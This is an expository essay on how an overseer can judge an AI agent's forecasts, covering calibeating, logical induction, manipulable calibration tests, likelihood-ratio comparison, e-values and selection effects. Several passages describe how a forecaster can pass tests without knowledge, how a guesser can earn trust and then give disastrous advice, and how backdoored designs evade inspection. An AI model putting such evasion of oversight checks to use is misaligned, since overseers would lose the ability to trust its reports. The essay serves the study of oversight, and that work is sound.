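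The scoring rule matters because a forecast that is good under one rule can lead to bad decisions. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that beating a forecaster in this way under squared error does not guarantee beating it under other proper scoring rules. Their simple averaging rule works for any scoring rule under which a small change in the forecast changes the loss only slightly. In the stockpile decision, the manufacturer's loss jumps when the forecast crosses 12%, so this result doesn't cover it.

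Suppose the guesser says the same thing about every supplier and an adversary controls the factories. Whenever the average shutdown rate so far is above 12%, the overseer buys a stockpile and the adversary keeps the next factory open. Otherwise, the overseer buys nothing and the adversary shuts the factory. In the long run, about 12% of the factories shut, and the overseer pays for every shutdown and every unnecessary stockpile, an average of about $113,000 per supplier. Always buying or never buying would each have cost $60,000 per supplier.

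Foster and Hart's remedy is for the overseer to group the results by both its own forecast and the guesser's, and to match the best score possible with those groups. This generally requires some randomness in the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer then acts on these forecasts, it has no regret in the long run, whatever the decision is worth, and it loses nothing by ignoring the guesser's original forecasts.

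### Questions that computation settles

A guesser can also get ahead on questions that need no new observations, such as whether a program will ever crash or what the trillionth digit of π is. An ideal Bayesian would already know the answers, because probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1. A real overseer has to forecast the answers before it finishes the calculation.

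*Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a standard for such forecasts, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The overseer's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell shares. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process reveals more and more theorems (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

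The overseer is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount. A trader runs in polynomial time if its calculations on day *n* take no more steps than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose the overseer sells shares in distant digits of π for 5 cents each, and each share pays $1 if its digit is a 7. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who keeps buying gains an average of 5 cents a share. At that price the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually raise it. If no fast method can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents, and it can get close long before anyone has calculated them.

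Garrabrant and colleagues' method can run on a computer, unlike Solomonoff induction. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) likens the method to online learning, where the overseer responds to new proofs by giving more weight to algorithms that have done well. A fast enough guesser is one of the algorithms that the overseer weighs.

The standard is weaker than a bound of 6.9 nats. It rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite amount, so a guesser can have a very long lucky streak. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation the overseer will need for a given task.

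### Strategies that must keep their promises

A logical inductor outputs probabilities, but an overseer often has to choose between proposals and sees only the reward from the one it chooses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for this case. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of strategies, each with a recommended option and a promised reward.

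The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. The agent must also keep testing any strategy that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, by doing what the strategy recommends. It can go on rejecting the strategy only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total the strategy predicted.

Oesterheld and colleagues meet both requirements with an auction. Each strategy has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every strategy also receives a small allowance each round, so even one that has lost everything will eventually get another chance.

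Suppose each round offers a choice between a fixed sum and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. A bold strategy always recommends the bet and promises 0.9. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the strategy loses an average of 0.4 each time it is tested. If its allowance in round *n* is 1/*n*, it receives about 7.5 in the first 1,000 rounds, enough for about 19 tests. In the next 999,000 rounds, it receives enough for only 17 more. A modest strategy that promises just under 0.5 delivers what it promises on average, so it doesn't run out of allowance. The agent therefore learns to take the bet when the fixed sum is below 0.5 and the fixed sum when it is above 0.5.

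Oesterheld and colleagues explain why they do not require rational agents to have low regret. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between an option that pays 0.5 and another that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first, and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the 0.5 every time, its regret grows each round because the other option would have paid 1. But if it switches, it gets nothing. Choosing at random can keep regret low, but they find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing, and their agent learns to take the 0.5 instead.

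The agent needs a little more computing time than the strategies it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet their standard for every strategy that runs within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself. Christiano's setting likewise makes the overseer slightly more powerful than the computation it judges. But the guarantees are only asymptotic, so an agent that meets the standard can first make any number of bad bets on digits of π.

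### When knowing less helps

Extra computing power can also make an overseer slower to learn. The forum post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* discusses an example that Christiano calls the paradox of ignorance.

Suppose two agents want to know whether a program works on every input. Both think there is a 10% chance that it does, and that if it doesn't, it has an independent 50% chance of working on each simple input. The weaker agent runs the program on five simple inputs, and it works on all of them. The agent's probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/32), or 78%. The stronger agent had already worked out from the code that the program would work on those five inputs. It learns nothing new from the tests, so it stays at 10% until it runs tests on harder inputs.

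The post argues that the stronger agent may be right, because it may know special reasons why the program works on those five inputs, and these leave less for the general claim to explain. A commenter replies that if every input has its own separate reason, the pattern starts to look like a coincidence, which should make the general claim more probable.

The commenter also points out that the stronger agent can't simply be the weaker one with five more facts. If it had learned those facts by updating in the usual way, it would already be at 78%. It must believe from the start that success on simple inputs is weaker evidence about the rest. The commenter still doesn't consider the paradox solved, because this doesn't explain when a more accurate prior leads to more accurate beliefs later.

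The weaker agent's advantage depends on which questions count. If the program works on every input, the weaker agent's log loss on the general question is 0.25 nats and the stronger agent's is 2.30. But the weaker agent also lost 2.05 nats on the five tests, whose results the stronger agent already knew, so the two tie over all six questions. If only the general question is scored, an overseer could therefore lose to a guesser that knows strictly less about the program.

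One way to recover the lost evidence is to ask what someone would have predicted without it. Another commenter suggests finding out by training language models only on texts from before a certain date. Someone who replied doubts that developers could keep out every trace of what happened later.

### What the overseer has to see

Hedge needs every forecaster's loss in every round, but the overseer can't observe some of those losses when it rejects a new supplier. It can accept some proposals at random, which increases its regret, or test strategies as Oesterheld and colleagues require. Neither method helps if the overseer can't tell whether a proposal was sound even after accepting it. For example, a computer with a backdoor works normally until someone uses the right code, so years of good service are weak evidence that a computer has no backdoor.

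The mixture, Hedge and calibeating also require the overseer to see the guesser's forecast before committing to its own. If the guesser predicts a series of coin tosses correctly and with certainty, but reveals each prediction only after the toss, the overseer can do no better than forecast 0.5 and falls another 0.69 nats behind with each toss. An agent that submits proposals without giving their probability of success causes a similar problem, because the overseer has no probability to average with its own.

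Finally, the overseer must be able to recover from its losses. A bound on regret limits the total but not when the losses occur, so a guesser could earn a high weight by advising well on a thousand cheap parts, then give disastrous advice about an entire factory. If the overseer scales losses so that a factory counts as 1, the parts count for almost nothing, and a regret of 19 would mean losing 19 factories. Repeatedly testing every bold strategy is no safer if a single failed test could bankrupt the manufacturer, because there would be no later rounds in which to catch up.

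## Can a track record separate luck from knowledge?

Hedge and calibeating let an overseer benefit from a guesser's forecasts without finding out why they succeed. To find out, the overseer has to examine the guesser's record, and a small difference in skill takes a long time to detect.

Suppose the overseer gives each event in a series a 0.5 chance and the guesser correctly gives each a 0.6 chance, so 60% of the events happen. The likelihood ratio is the probability the guesser gave to what happened, divided by the probability the overseer gave to it. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The ratio's logarithm therefore grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats per event. A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of 3.0 nats, so the guesser needs about 150 events to reach it.

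That is only the average. After 150 questions, the guesser has a 53% chance of being at 20 to 1 or better and an 11% chance of being behind the overseer. It needs about 400 questions for a 90% chance of being at 20 to 1. Other disagreements take more or less time:

| Overseer's forecast | Guesser's forecast (correct) | Average gain per question, in nats | Questions to reach 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
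| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.193 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 380 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 3.20 | 1 |

A guesser that correctly believes shutdowns are twice as common as the overseer thinks would need a record of 380 suppliers to show it. A guesser that gives a 90% chance of a shutdown where the overseer gives 2% gains a likelihood ratio of 45 to 1 in its favor if that shutdown happens. But one such success is weak evidence when many agents make bold forecasts. Denrell and Fang found that the economists who best predicted extreme outcomes did worse overall.

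The odds that the guesser knows something also depend on how common the overseer thought knowledge was beforehand, so a ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't make those odds 20 to 1. If the overseer thought that one agent in 1,000 had real knowledge, the ratio raises the chance to only about 2%. Luck can also produce a ratio this high when many agents are tested. If 1,000 agents who know nothing predict 150 fair coin tosses, each time giving a probability of 0.6 to a side picked at random, about nine of them will be right at least 90 times, which is enough to reach 20 to 1.

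### Passing a test without knowledge

An overseer with no forecasts of its own might test the guesser by checking whether it is calibrated. A forecaster can pass this test by knowing only the average frequency of rain and forecasting it every day. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews a result the two published in 1998, which shows that someone who knows nothing about the weather, not even that average, can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days.

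The forecaster has to randomise because, as in Putnam's argument, weather that always did the opposite of the forecast would defeat any method that involved no chance. But the weather can't always do the opposite of a forecast that depends on a coin the forecaster has yet to toss.

Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable method exists by imagining a game between the forecaster and Nature, a player who decides the weather:

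1. Nature chooses a sequence of wet and dry days, perhaps by lottery. The forecaster wants a low calibration error, and Nature wants a high one.
2. Suppose that Nature has to reveal its lottery first, though not the result. Each day, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. If the game is long enough, its expected calibration error is at most 1/*k*.
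3. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each has finitely many strategies. It implies that if players may randomise, revealing one's lottery first is no disadvantage. The forecaster therefore has a random method that does equally well without knowing Nature's lottery.

A stricter test could check calibration on days that follow a particular weather pattern. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever. A forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could pick out from the weather so far. Such a forecaster will look good in hindsight, but the next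 forecast may still be poor.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in the same year. It applies to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, using the forecasts and the weather, and that has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Somebody who knows only how the test works can choose forecasts at random in a way that also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be.

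The proof uses the same game, except that the forecaster wins by passing the test. Choosing at random among kinds of weather produces another kind of weather, with its own probability of rain each day. A forecaster who knew the odds of each choice could state those probabilities and would, by assumption, pass 95% of the time. A more general minimax theorem then gives a forecasting method that doesn't require knowing those odds.

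If a test lasts one day and the true chance of rain is 0.5, a rule that fails a forecast of 0.5 when the day is wet, or one that fails it when the day is dry, will fail a truthful forecaster half the time. To avoid this, the test must pass everyone who says 0.5, whether or not they know the true chance. A 100-day test could fail someone who said 0.5 every day if it rained on 95 of them, but a cleverer forecaster who was just as ignorant would raise their forecasts as the rain continued.

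Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random choice among the possible tests. Removing the deadline doesn't help either if the test uses only the forecasts actually made, as Eran Shmaya showed in 2008. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, report that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but that they must use predictions conditional on data that have not yet appeared. An overseer could perhaps get such predictions by running an AI agent on invented histories. But Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail.

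The impossibility results have weaknesses that an overseer could exploit:

- **Computation.** Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes may spell out a number followed by its factors. It fails anyone who gave a low probability to a correct list of factors that then appears. To pass in ignorance, a forecaster would have to factor the numbers itself, for which Foster and Vohra considered an efficient method unlikely to exist.
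- **Assumptions about the process.** The order of the outcomes may carry no information, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test for this case that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate. It requires unlimited data, and the paper shows that the impossibility returns if the data are finite.
- **The overseer's own prior.** Colin Stewart (2009) shows that effective testing is generally possible if an informed forecaster may fail in cases that the tester's prior makes improbable.

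Stewart's tester is in much the same position as the overseer, since both have a prior. The test has only a small chance of failing an informed forecaster, but that chance is calculated from the prior. If the overseer's prior gave little weight to the actual world, the test may reject a forecaster who knows the truth.

### Failing a test without being irrational

A calibration test can also make a good reasoner look bad. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) describes a quiz in which about 200 people were asked which of two American cities had more people. They were 75% confident on average, but only 45% of their answers were right. Psychologists often conclude from such results that people are irrationally overconfident.

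Dorst objects that this confuses how often people are right with how confident their evidence entitles them to be. Inferring irrationality from poor calibration requires assuming that people who reasoned well would be right about as often as they expected. Someone who rationally gives each of many claims an 80% chance must expect about 80% of them to be true, but an observer with more information may have good reason to expect a different proportion.

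In one of Dorst's examples, Georgie is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook, but she may have drawn the right conclusions from what she read. In another example, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, a rational forecaster gives each toss a 60% chance of heads, but is certain to be miscalibrated on these tosses because either all ten will land heads or none will.

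Suppliers along one river can be like tosses of that coin. Suppose a flood would shut all fifty of them, nothing else would shut any, and the chance of a flood is 2%. An overseer that gives each supplier a 2% chance of shutting is right, but it will see either no shutdowns or fifty. The fifty forecasts also count as only one piece of evidence, because the flood settles them all. If the guesser said 90% for each supplier and the flood came, the evidence favours the guesser over the overseer by 45 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the suppliers were independent would wrongly give 45 to the fiftieth power.

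Bad luck can have the same effect even when the questions are independent. In another of Dorst's examples, a coin with a known 60% chance of heads lands heads in only 30 of 100 tosses. Anyone who gave each toss a 60% chance of heads was unlucky, not overconfident. But the probability of so few heads is about one in a billion. If the overseer only believes the chance is 60%, rather than knowing it, it should doubt that belief before it blames bad luck.

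Dorst recommends that calibration studies predict how far rational people would depart from calibration on a particular test, then compare that prediction with how people actually perform. He also considers calibration scores a good guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were and how to do better. An overseer can therefore still use an agent's record to correct its forecasts, but the record gives much weaker grounds for concluding that the agent reasons badly, since the agent may have had misleading data.

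### Comparing two forecasters

An overseer that makes its own forecasts can compare them with the guesser's, which avoids much of the difficulty of testing one forecaster alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a likelihood-ratio test, which picks the forecaster who gave the whole record of outcomes a higher probability. If one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, then with high probability either the test picks that forecaster or the other's forecasts have been close to the true probabilities. The number of questions needed depends on the precision required, not on what the forecasters are predicting.

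A short calculation shows why. It uses the square root of a ratio, the uninformed forecaster's probability for the record divided by the informed forecaster's. If the uninformed forecast on the next question is 0.5 and the informed forecast is 0.6, and 0.6 is correct, that question multiplies the average value of the square root by 0.6 × √(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × √(0.5/0.4), or about 0.995. The multiplier is never above 0.995 when the forecasts are at least 0.1 apart, so after 600 such questions the average is below 0.05. The square root is at least 1 whenever the uninformed forecaster is level or ahead, so that happens less than 5% of the time.

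Sandroni's argument fails when someone knows the result of Nature's lottery. Suppose a lottery each night sets the next day's chance of rain at either 80% or 20%, with equal odds. For anyone who can't see the result, the chance of rain is 50%, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 is stating the true probabilities and should pass a good test when judged alone. But that forecaster falls behind one who sees the result and says 0.8 or 0.2, by an average of 0.19 nats a day. At that rate, the lead reaches 20 to 1 in sixteen days.

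*Testing Multiple Forecasters*, by Feinberg and Stewart, uses the same advantage in a different test, which groups days by the combination of forecasts made and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. In the example, it rains on 80% of the days when one forecaster says 0.5 and the other says 0.8, so the forecaster who always says 0.5 fails. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes, whatever the others do.

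The guarantees are weaker if neither forecaster is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains, with one forecaster always saying 60% and the other always saying 10%. The likelihood ratio favours the first by an average of 0.49 nats a day and typically reaches 20 to 1 within about a week. This ranking is correct, but the winner still gives the wrong probability every day. A guesser that beats a poor overseer by 20 to 1 may therefore know very little.

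A comparison that has to certify real knowledge can be manipulated. As Foster and Vohra explain, *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) considers a test that must select a forecaster who knows the truth if there is one. If there is none, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that pass however the data turn out. A similar problem arises when the guesser knows how the overseer makes its forecasts, because the overseer's forecasts and the comparison rule then amount to a known test, to which the results about a single forecaster apply.

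Even when one forecaster is informed, the likelihood ratio can slightly favour a bolder rival forever. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) gives an example in which two forecasters disagree only on the first day. Suppose the overseer correctly gives a factory a 98% chance of staying open in its first year, while the guesser says 100%. Both correctly say 100% in every later year. If the factory survives the first year, which it does 98% of the time, the ratio favours the guesser by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and never changes. A test that picks whoever is ahead will then choose the guesser, however much more data it uses.

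Kavaler and Smorodinsky's remedy is to name a winner only if the ratio grows without limit. An informed forecaster then has no chance of losing to an uninformed one. Their later paper adapts the test to finite records by converting the ratio into a degree of confidence. A ratio of 20 to 1 becomes 95%, and the guesser's lead of 1.02 to 1 becomes 50.5%. They prove in both papers that their test is essentially the only one that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as treating the two forecasters alike. No test can always identify the informed forecaster, because the two may disagree too little or too briefly for the outcomes to show which one is informed.

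### Allowing ignorance that does no harm

An overseer may not need to know whether an agent is ignorant if following it does no damage. Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, study a decision maker who has an initial theory of how events unfold and acts on it to get the best payoff. Someone then offers a new theory, which may be a fabrication. Echenique and Shmaya prove that there is a test with two properties:

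- If the new theory is true, it is guaranteed to pass.
- If it is false, it passes only when adopting it would not cause substantial harm, compared with keeping the initial theory.

The test builds on the likelihood ratio but treats the theories differently. In a simplified version for log loss, the overseer follows the guesser's forecasts from the start and stops if the likelihood ratio ever favors its own forecasts by more than 20 to 1. As long as the guesser passes, the overseer's total log loss is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, higher than if it had used its own forecasts. A guesser that states the true probabilities will fail at most one time in twenty, because chance seldom produces so large a ratio against the truth.

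A guesser that always says 0.6 when the true chance is 0.5 falls behind the overseer by an average of 0.02 nats per question. It may last about 150 questions, but the damage accumulates just as slowly. A guesser that says 90% when the true chance of a shutdown is 2% falls 2.3 nats further behind each time a supplier stays open, so it fails after two in a row.

In this simplified version, the limit doesn't cover the forecast that makes the guesser fail. With the second supplier, the damage reaches 4.6 nats. If a guesser gives a flood no chance and the flood comes, its log loss is infinite, and it fails the test too late to prevent that loss. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem with fund managers, who can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a risk of large losses. If such a loss has a 2% chance each year, a manager has an 82% chance of going ten years without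 one.

Echenique and Shmaya's guarantee also depends on the overseer's initial theory. If that theory leaves out floods, a guesser who also leaves them out can pass, because following the guesser would do no more damage than the overseer would have done alone. An overseer with a better initial theory might reject the same guesser. Echenique and Shmaya therefore consider a society of decision makers who start from different theories. Under some versions of the test, the society collectively rejects most theories, including true ones, while under others it accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

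## What can an overseer guarantee in expectation?

No overseer can guarantee that it will be at least as accurate as the guesser on every question because, as Christiano noted in *Towards formalizing universality*, even learning a true fact will almost certainly move some beliefs further from the truth.

Suppose a die has landed on 2. Two people give each face a probability of 1/6, and then one of them learns that the number is even. That person's probabilities for 2 and 4 both rise to 1/3, so they are now more accurate than the other person about whether the die landed on 2, but less accurate about whether it landed on 4.

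Learning a true fact raises the probability of some false claims unless the fact settles every question. If the fact had a probability of *f*, learning it divides the probability of every claim that implies it by *f*. For example, "the number is 4" implies "the number is even". If "the number is even" had a probability of 1/2, learning it doubles the probability of "the number is 4", even though that claim is false.

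An overseer can make a weaker promise about its average loss, with each possible outcome weighted by the probability the overseer gives it. In an example with ten yes-or-no questions, the overseer treats the questions as independent and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The guesser picks one answer to each question and gives it a probability of 0.9. On every question the guesser gets right, its log loss is lower than the overseer's, at 0.11 nats compared with 0.69. On every question it gets wrong, its loss is 2.30 and the overseer's is still 0.69.

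### The expected gap

By the overseer's probabilities, the guesser beats the overseer by 0.59 nats on half the questions and trails by 1.61 nats on the other half. The guesser's expected loss is therefore 0.51 nats per question higher than the overseer's, or 5.1 nats higher over all ten.

No other choice of forecasts would make the expected gap favour the guesser. Let the overseer give each possible outcome a probability *p*, and let the guesser give it *q*. By the overseer's probabilities:

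guesser's expected loss − overseer's expected loss = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The sum on the right, taken over all outcomes, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. The proof that it is never negative uses the fact that ln *x* is never larger than *x* − 1. Putting *q*/*p* in place of *x* gives:

Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) ≤ Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* = 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the negative of the expected gap, so the expected gap is at least zero. It equals zero only if the two forecasts are the same, because ln *x* = *x* − 1 only when *x* = 1.

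Every proper scoring rule gives a similar guarantee. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that each rule has its own formula for the gap in expected score, and that this gap is never negative. For squared error, the gap is the squared difference between the forecasts, or 0.16 per question in the example.

But they warn that a common way of reporting scores breaks this guarantee. Weather forecasters often use skill scores, which measure how much of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score a forecaster has closed. Suppose the reference forecast for a single event is 0.3 and the overseer believes the probability is 0.5. Under squared error, the overseer gets its best expected skill score by reporting 0.16 instead of 0.5. The skill score divides the overseer's error by the reference's error, which is smaller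 when the event doesn't happen, so the overseer's errors count for more in that case. The distortion fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, and subtracting one total loss from the other avoids it.

The guarantee also requires the overseer's probability to take the guesser's forecast into account. The overseer in the ten-question example meets this requirement, because it has seen the guesser's forecasts and still thinks 0.5 is right. The overseer in the rainy town says 0.5 whatever the guesser says, so it should expect to lose if it knows how often the guesser is right.

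An expected gap of 5.1 nats leaves some room for luck:

| Guesser's right answers | Chance, by the overseer's probabilities | Guesser's lead, in nats | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5.9 | 357 |
| 9 | 10/1,024 | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 45/1,024 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 120/1,024 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 210/1,024 | −2.9 | 0.054 |
| 5 or fewer | 638/1,024 | −5.1 or worse | 0.006 or less |

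The guesser comes out ahead if it gets at least eight answers right, which has a probability of 56/1,024, or 5.5%.

### How lucky can one guesser be?

The likelihood ratio *q*/*p*, averaged over all possible results using the overseer's probabilities *p*, is exactly 1. This holds for any two forecasts that give every outcome some probability, because the average is Σ *p* × (*q*/*p*) = Σ *q*, and the guesser's probabilities *q* add up to 1.

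An average ratio of 1 may seem hard to square with an expected deficit of 5.1 nats, but a few large ratios supply nearly all of it. Results with eight or more right answers have only a 5.5% chance, yet they contribute 0.93 of the total. (The guesser would put its own chance of getting at least eight right at 93%, because multiplying the overseer's probability for a result by the likelihood ratio gives the guesser's probability for it.)

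The average limits the chance of a ratio of *k* or more to 1/*k*. If the chance were greater, these results alone would push the average above *k* × 1/*k*, which is 1, because no ratio is negative. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) applies to any non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. The overseer therefore has at most a 5% chance of finishing 3 nats or more behind, and at most a 0.1% chance of finishing 6.9 nats or more behind. In the example, a ratio of 20 requires nine right answers, and the chance of at least nine is 1.1%.

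That limit applies at a time fixed in advance, but people often check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) compares this to gamblers stopping when they are ahead. It cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. In the ten-question example, the ratio reaches 20 at some point if the guesser gets the first six answers right, or eight of the first nine. The chance of this is 2.7%, while the chance that the ratio is at least 20 after the tenth question is 1.1%.

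In 1939, Jean Ville proved that the limit of 1/*k* still holds when someone watches the ratio for ever. The argument treats the ratio as a gambler's money:

1. The guesser starts with $1. On each question it puts 90% of its money on its favoured answer and 10% on the other. At the overseer's odds, each dollar on the right answer returns $2, so the guesser's money grows by a factor of 1.8 when its favoured answer is right and shrinks to 0.2 of its value when it is wrong. Its money always equals the likelihood ratio.
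2. By the overseer's probabilities, every bet is fair, because 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. The guesser's average wealth therefore stays at $1.
3. Now suppose the guesser stops betting as soon as it has at least $*k*. Keeping the money is also fair, so the average is still $1 on any later date.
4. If the guesser has reached $*k* by that date, it still has at least $*k*. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most 1/*k*.
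5. The limit is the same for every date, so it holds however long the betting continues.

A gambler making a series of fair bets has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025).

Some guessers have exactly the chance of reaching the threshold that the limit allows. A guesser that gives each of its answers a probability of 1 doubles the ratio with every right answer and reduces it to zero with its first mistake. To reach 16, it needs four right answers in a row, which has a probability of 1/16. A less extreme guesser tends to overshoot the threshold, so it gets there less often. With forecasts of 0.9, for example, five right answers in a row bring the ratio to 18.9.

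*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much difference this makes when the guesser forecasts 0.9 and the overseer 0.5. The chance of reaching 20 within fifty questions is 3.5% if the overseer is right and 99.96% if the guesser is. When the guesser forecasts 0.6, it is much harder to tell which of them is right. Even with 150 questions, the chance of reaching 20 is 3% if the overseer is right and 64% if the guesser is.

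The guesser can also change its forecasts, or even their subject, over time. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, imagines someone who doubts a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day whether to forecast rain, temperature or something else. The doubter starts with $1 and bets at the forecaster's odds, never risking more than they have. If they hold $1,000 after a year or two, Shafer considers this convincing evidence against the forecaster. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of ever reaching that sum was at most one in 1,000.

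### Choosing among 1,024 guessers

The limit of 1/*k* applies only to a guesser named in advance. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Suppose there is a guesser for each pattern, and each gives every one of its answers a probability of 0.9. Whatever the outcomes, one guesser will get all ten right and have a ratio of 357. Another ten will get one wrong and have a ratio of 39.7, and 45 more will get two wrong and have a ratio of 4.4. A developer who keeps the top scorer will always end up with one that is 5.9 nats ahead of the overseer, through the same kind of luck that decides Aldous's tournaments.

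We can combine all 1,024 guessers into one forecaster by giving them equal starting weights. Its likelihood ratio is the average of theirs, which is exactly 1 whatever happens. On the first question, half the guessers have a ratio of 1.8 and half have 0.2, which averages to 1. Each half then splits evenly on the second question, so the average is multiplied by 1 again, and the same happens on every later question. The combined forecast is 0.5 every time, so the guessers as a group have no information that the overseer lacks.

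This suggests correcting for selection by dividing the winner's payout by the total staked on all the bets. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 slightly different chemicals and finds an effect, significant at the 5% level, only on the last try. This is like betting $1 on each test, losing the first 19 bets and receiving $20 on the 20th. The scientist staked $20 in total, so the score is 20/20, or 1. The 1,024 guessers together stake $1,024, so the winner's $357 is a score of 0.35. In nats, dividing by the total stake subtracts ln(1,024), or 6.9, which is more than the winner's lead of 5.9.

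The correction works for any number of guessers. With *N* of them, the combined forecaster's ratio is at least the best guesser's ratio divided by *N*. By Ville's inequality, the chance that any of them ever reaches *k* × *N* is therefore at most 1/*k*. To be as convincing as a single guesser with a ratio of 20, the best of 1,024 guessers would need a ratio of 20,480, which takes 17 right answers in a row.

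Vovk and Wang show that averaging is valid even if the guessers' results depend on one another. Here the dependence is complete, since if one guesser gets everything right, the guesser with the opposite answers gets everything wrong. But averaging can be too harsh when each attempt uses new data. Shafer points out that the scientist's final score of 1 would be unfair if the first 19 experiments had been promising. Twenty scores of 1.2 average 1.2, but a gambler who staked the winnings from each experiment on the next would finish with 38 times the original stake. The 1,024 guessers can't carry their winnings forward like this because they all bet on the same ten outcomes.

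The overseer can weight the guessers unequally. If it had given one of them 10% of the weight and that guesser had a perfect run, the combined ratio would be at least 35.7. But Ramdas and colleagues stress that the weights must be chosen without looking at the data. Someone who waits for the answers and then puts all the weight on the winner will get a ratio of 357 every time.

The timing of the choice matters only relative to the answers being scored. If a developer picks one guesser before the ten answers are known, that guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect run, however the developer picked it. If the developer waits for the answers and keeps the winner, a perfect run is certain. The developer can still test that winner fairly by scoring it on ten new questions, with the ratio reset to 1. If the winner keeps assigning 0.9 to its guesses, its expected loss on those questions, by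 the overseer's probabilities, is again 5.1 nats higher than the overseer's.

### Covering the whole search

The backdoor with 10,000 possible codes shows why Christiano wanted the overseer's guarantee to cover the whole process, including the search that picked the computation. If 10,000 agents each propose a computer design that relies on a different code, an overseer that considers each design separately gives it a 0.01% chance of causing a break-in, and might accept them all. An overseer that considered how the designs were produced would see that a break-in was certain and could reject them all.

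A process that delivers only one design may be just as dangerous. If a search picks a code without trying any, the chance of a break-in is still 0.01%, but if it tries every code on the real computer and keeps the one that works, the chance is 100%. The two searches could deliver the same design, so the overseer can't tell them apart by studying the design. The overseer needs to know what the search tested and found.

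Some searches find knowledge rather than lucky guesses. Christiano considers a computation that searches for a simple program that labels a set of training images well, then runs that program on a new image. He expects the program's conclusions to be accurate in some respects because it has worked in practice, even if nobody can explain why. An overseer that ignored the program because nobody could explain it would be worse informed than the computation it was judging.

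How much the overseer can learn from a search depends on what it thought possible beforehand. In the ten-question example, it was sure that every question was an independent coin toss, so it learned nothing from the winner's record. Suppose instead that it had given a 1% chance to the hypothesis that one of the 1,024 guessers, equally likely to be any of them, is right 90% of the time. After the ten answers, the probability that the winner is that guesser has risen from about 0.001% to 0.35%. But the probability that such a guesser exists is still 1%, because the combined ratio is 1. Some guesser was certain to have a perfect run, so the run is no evidence that anyone in the group has knowledge.

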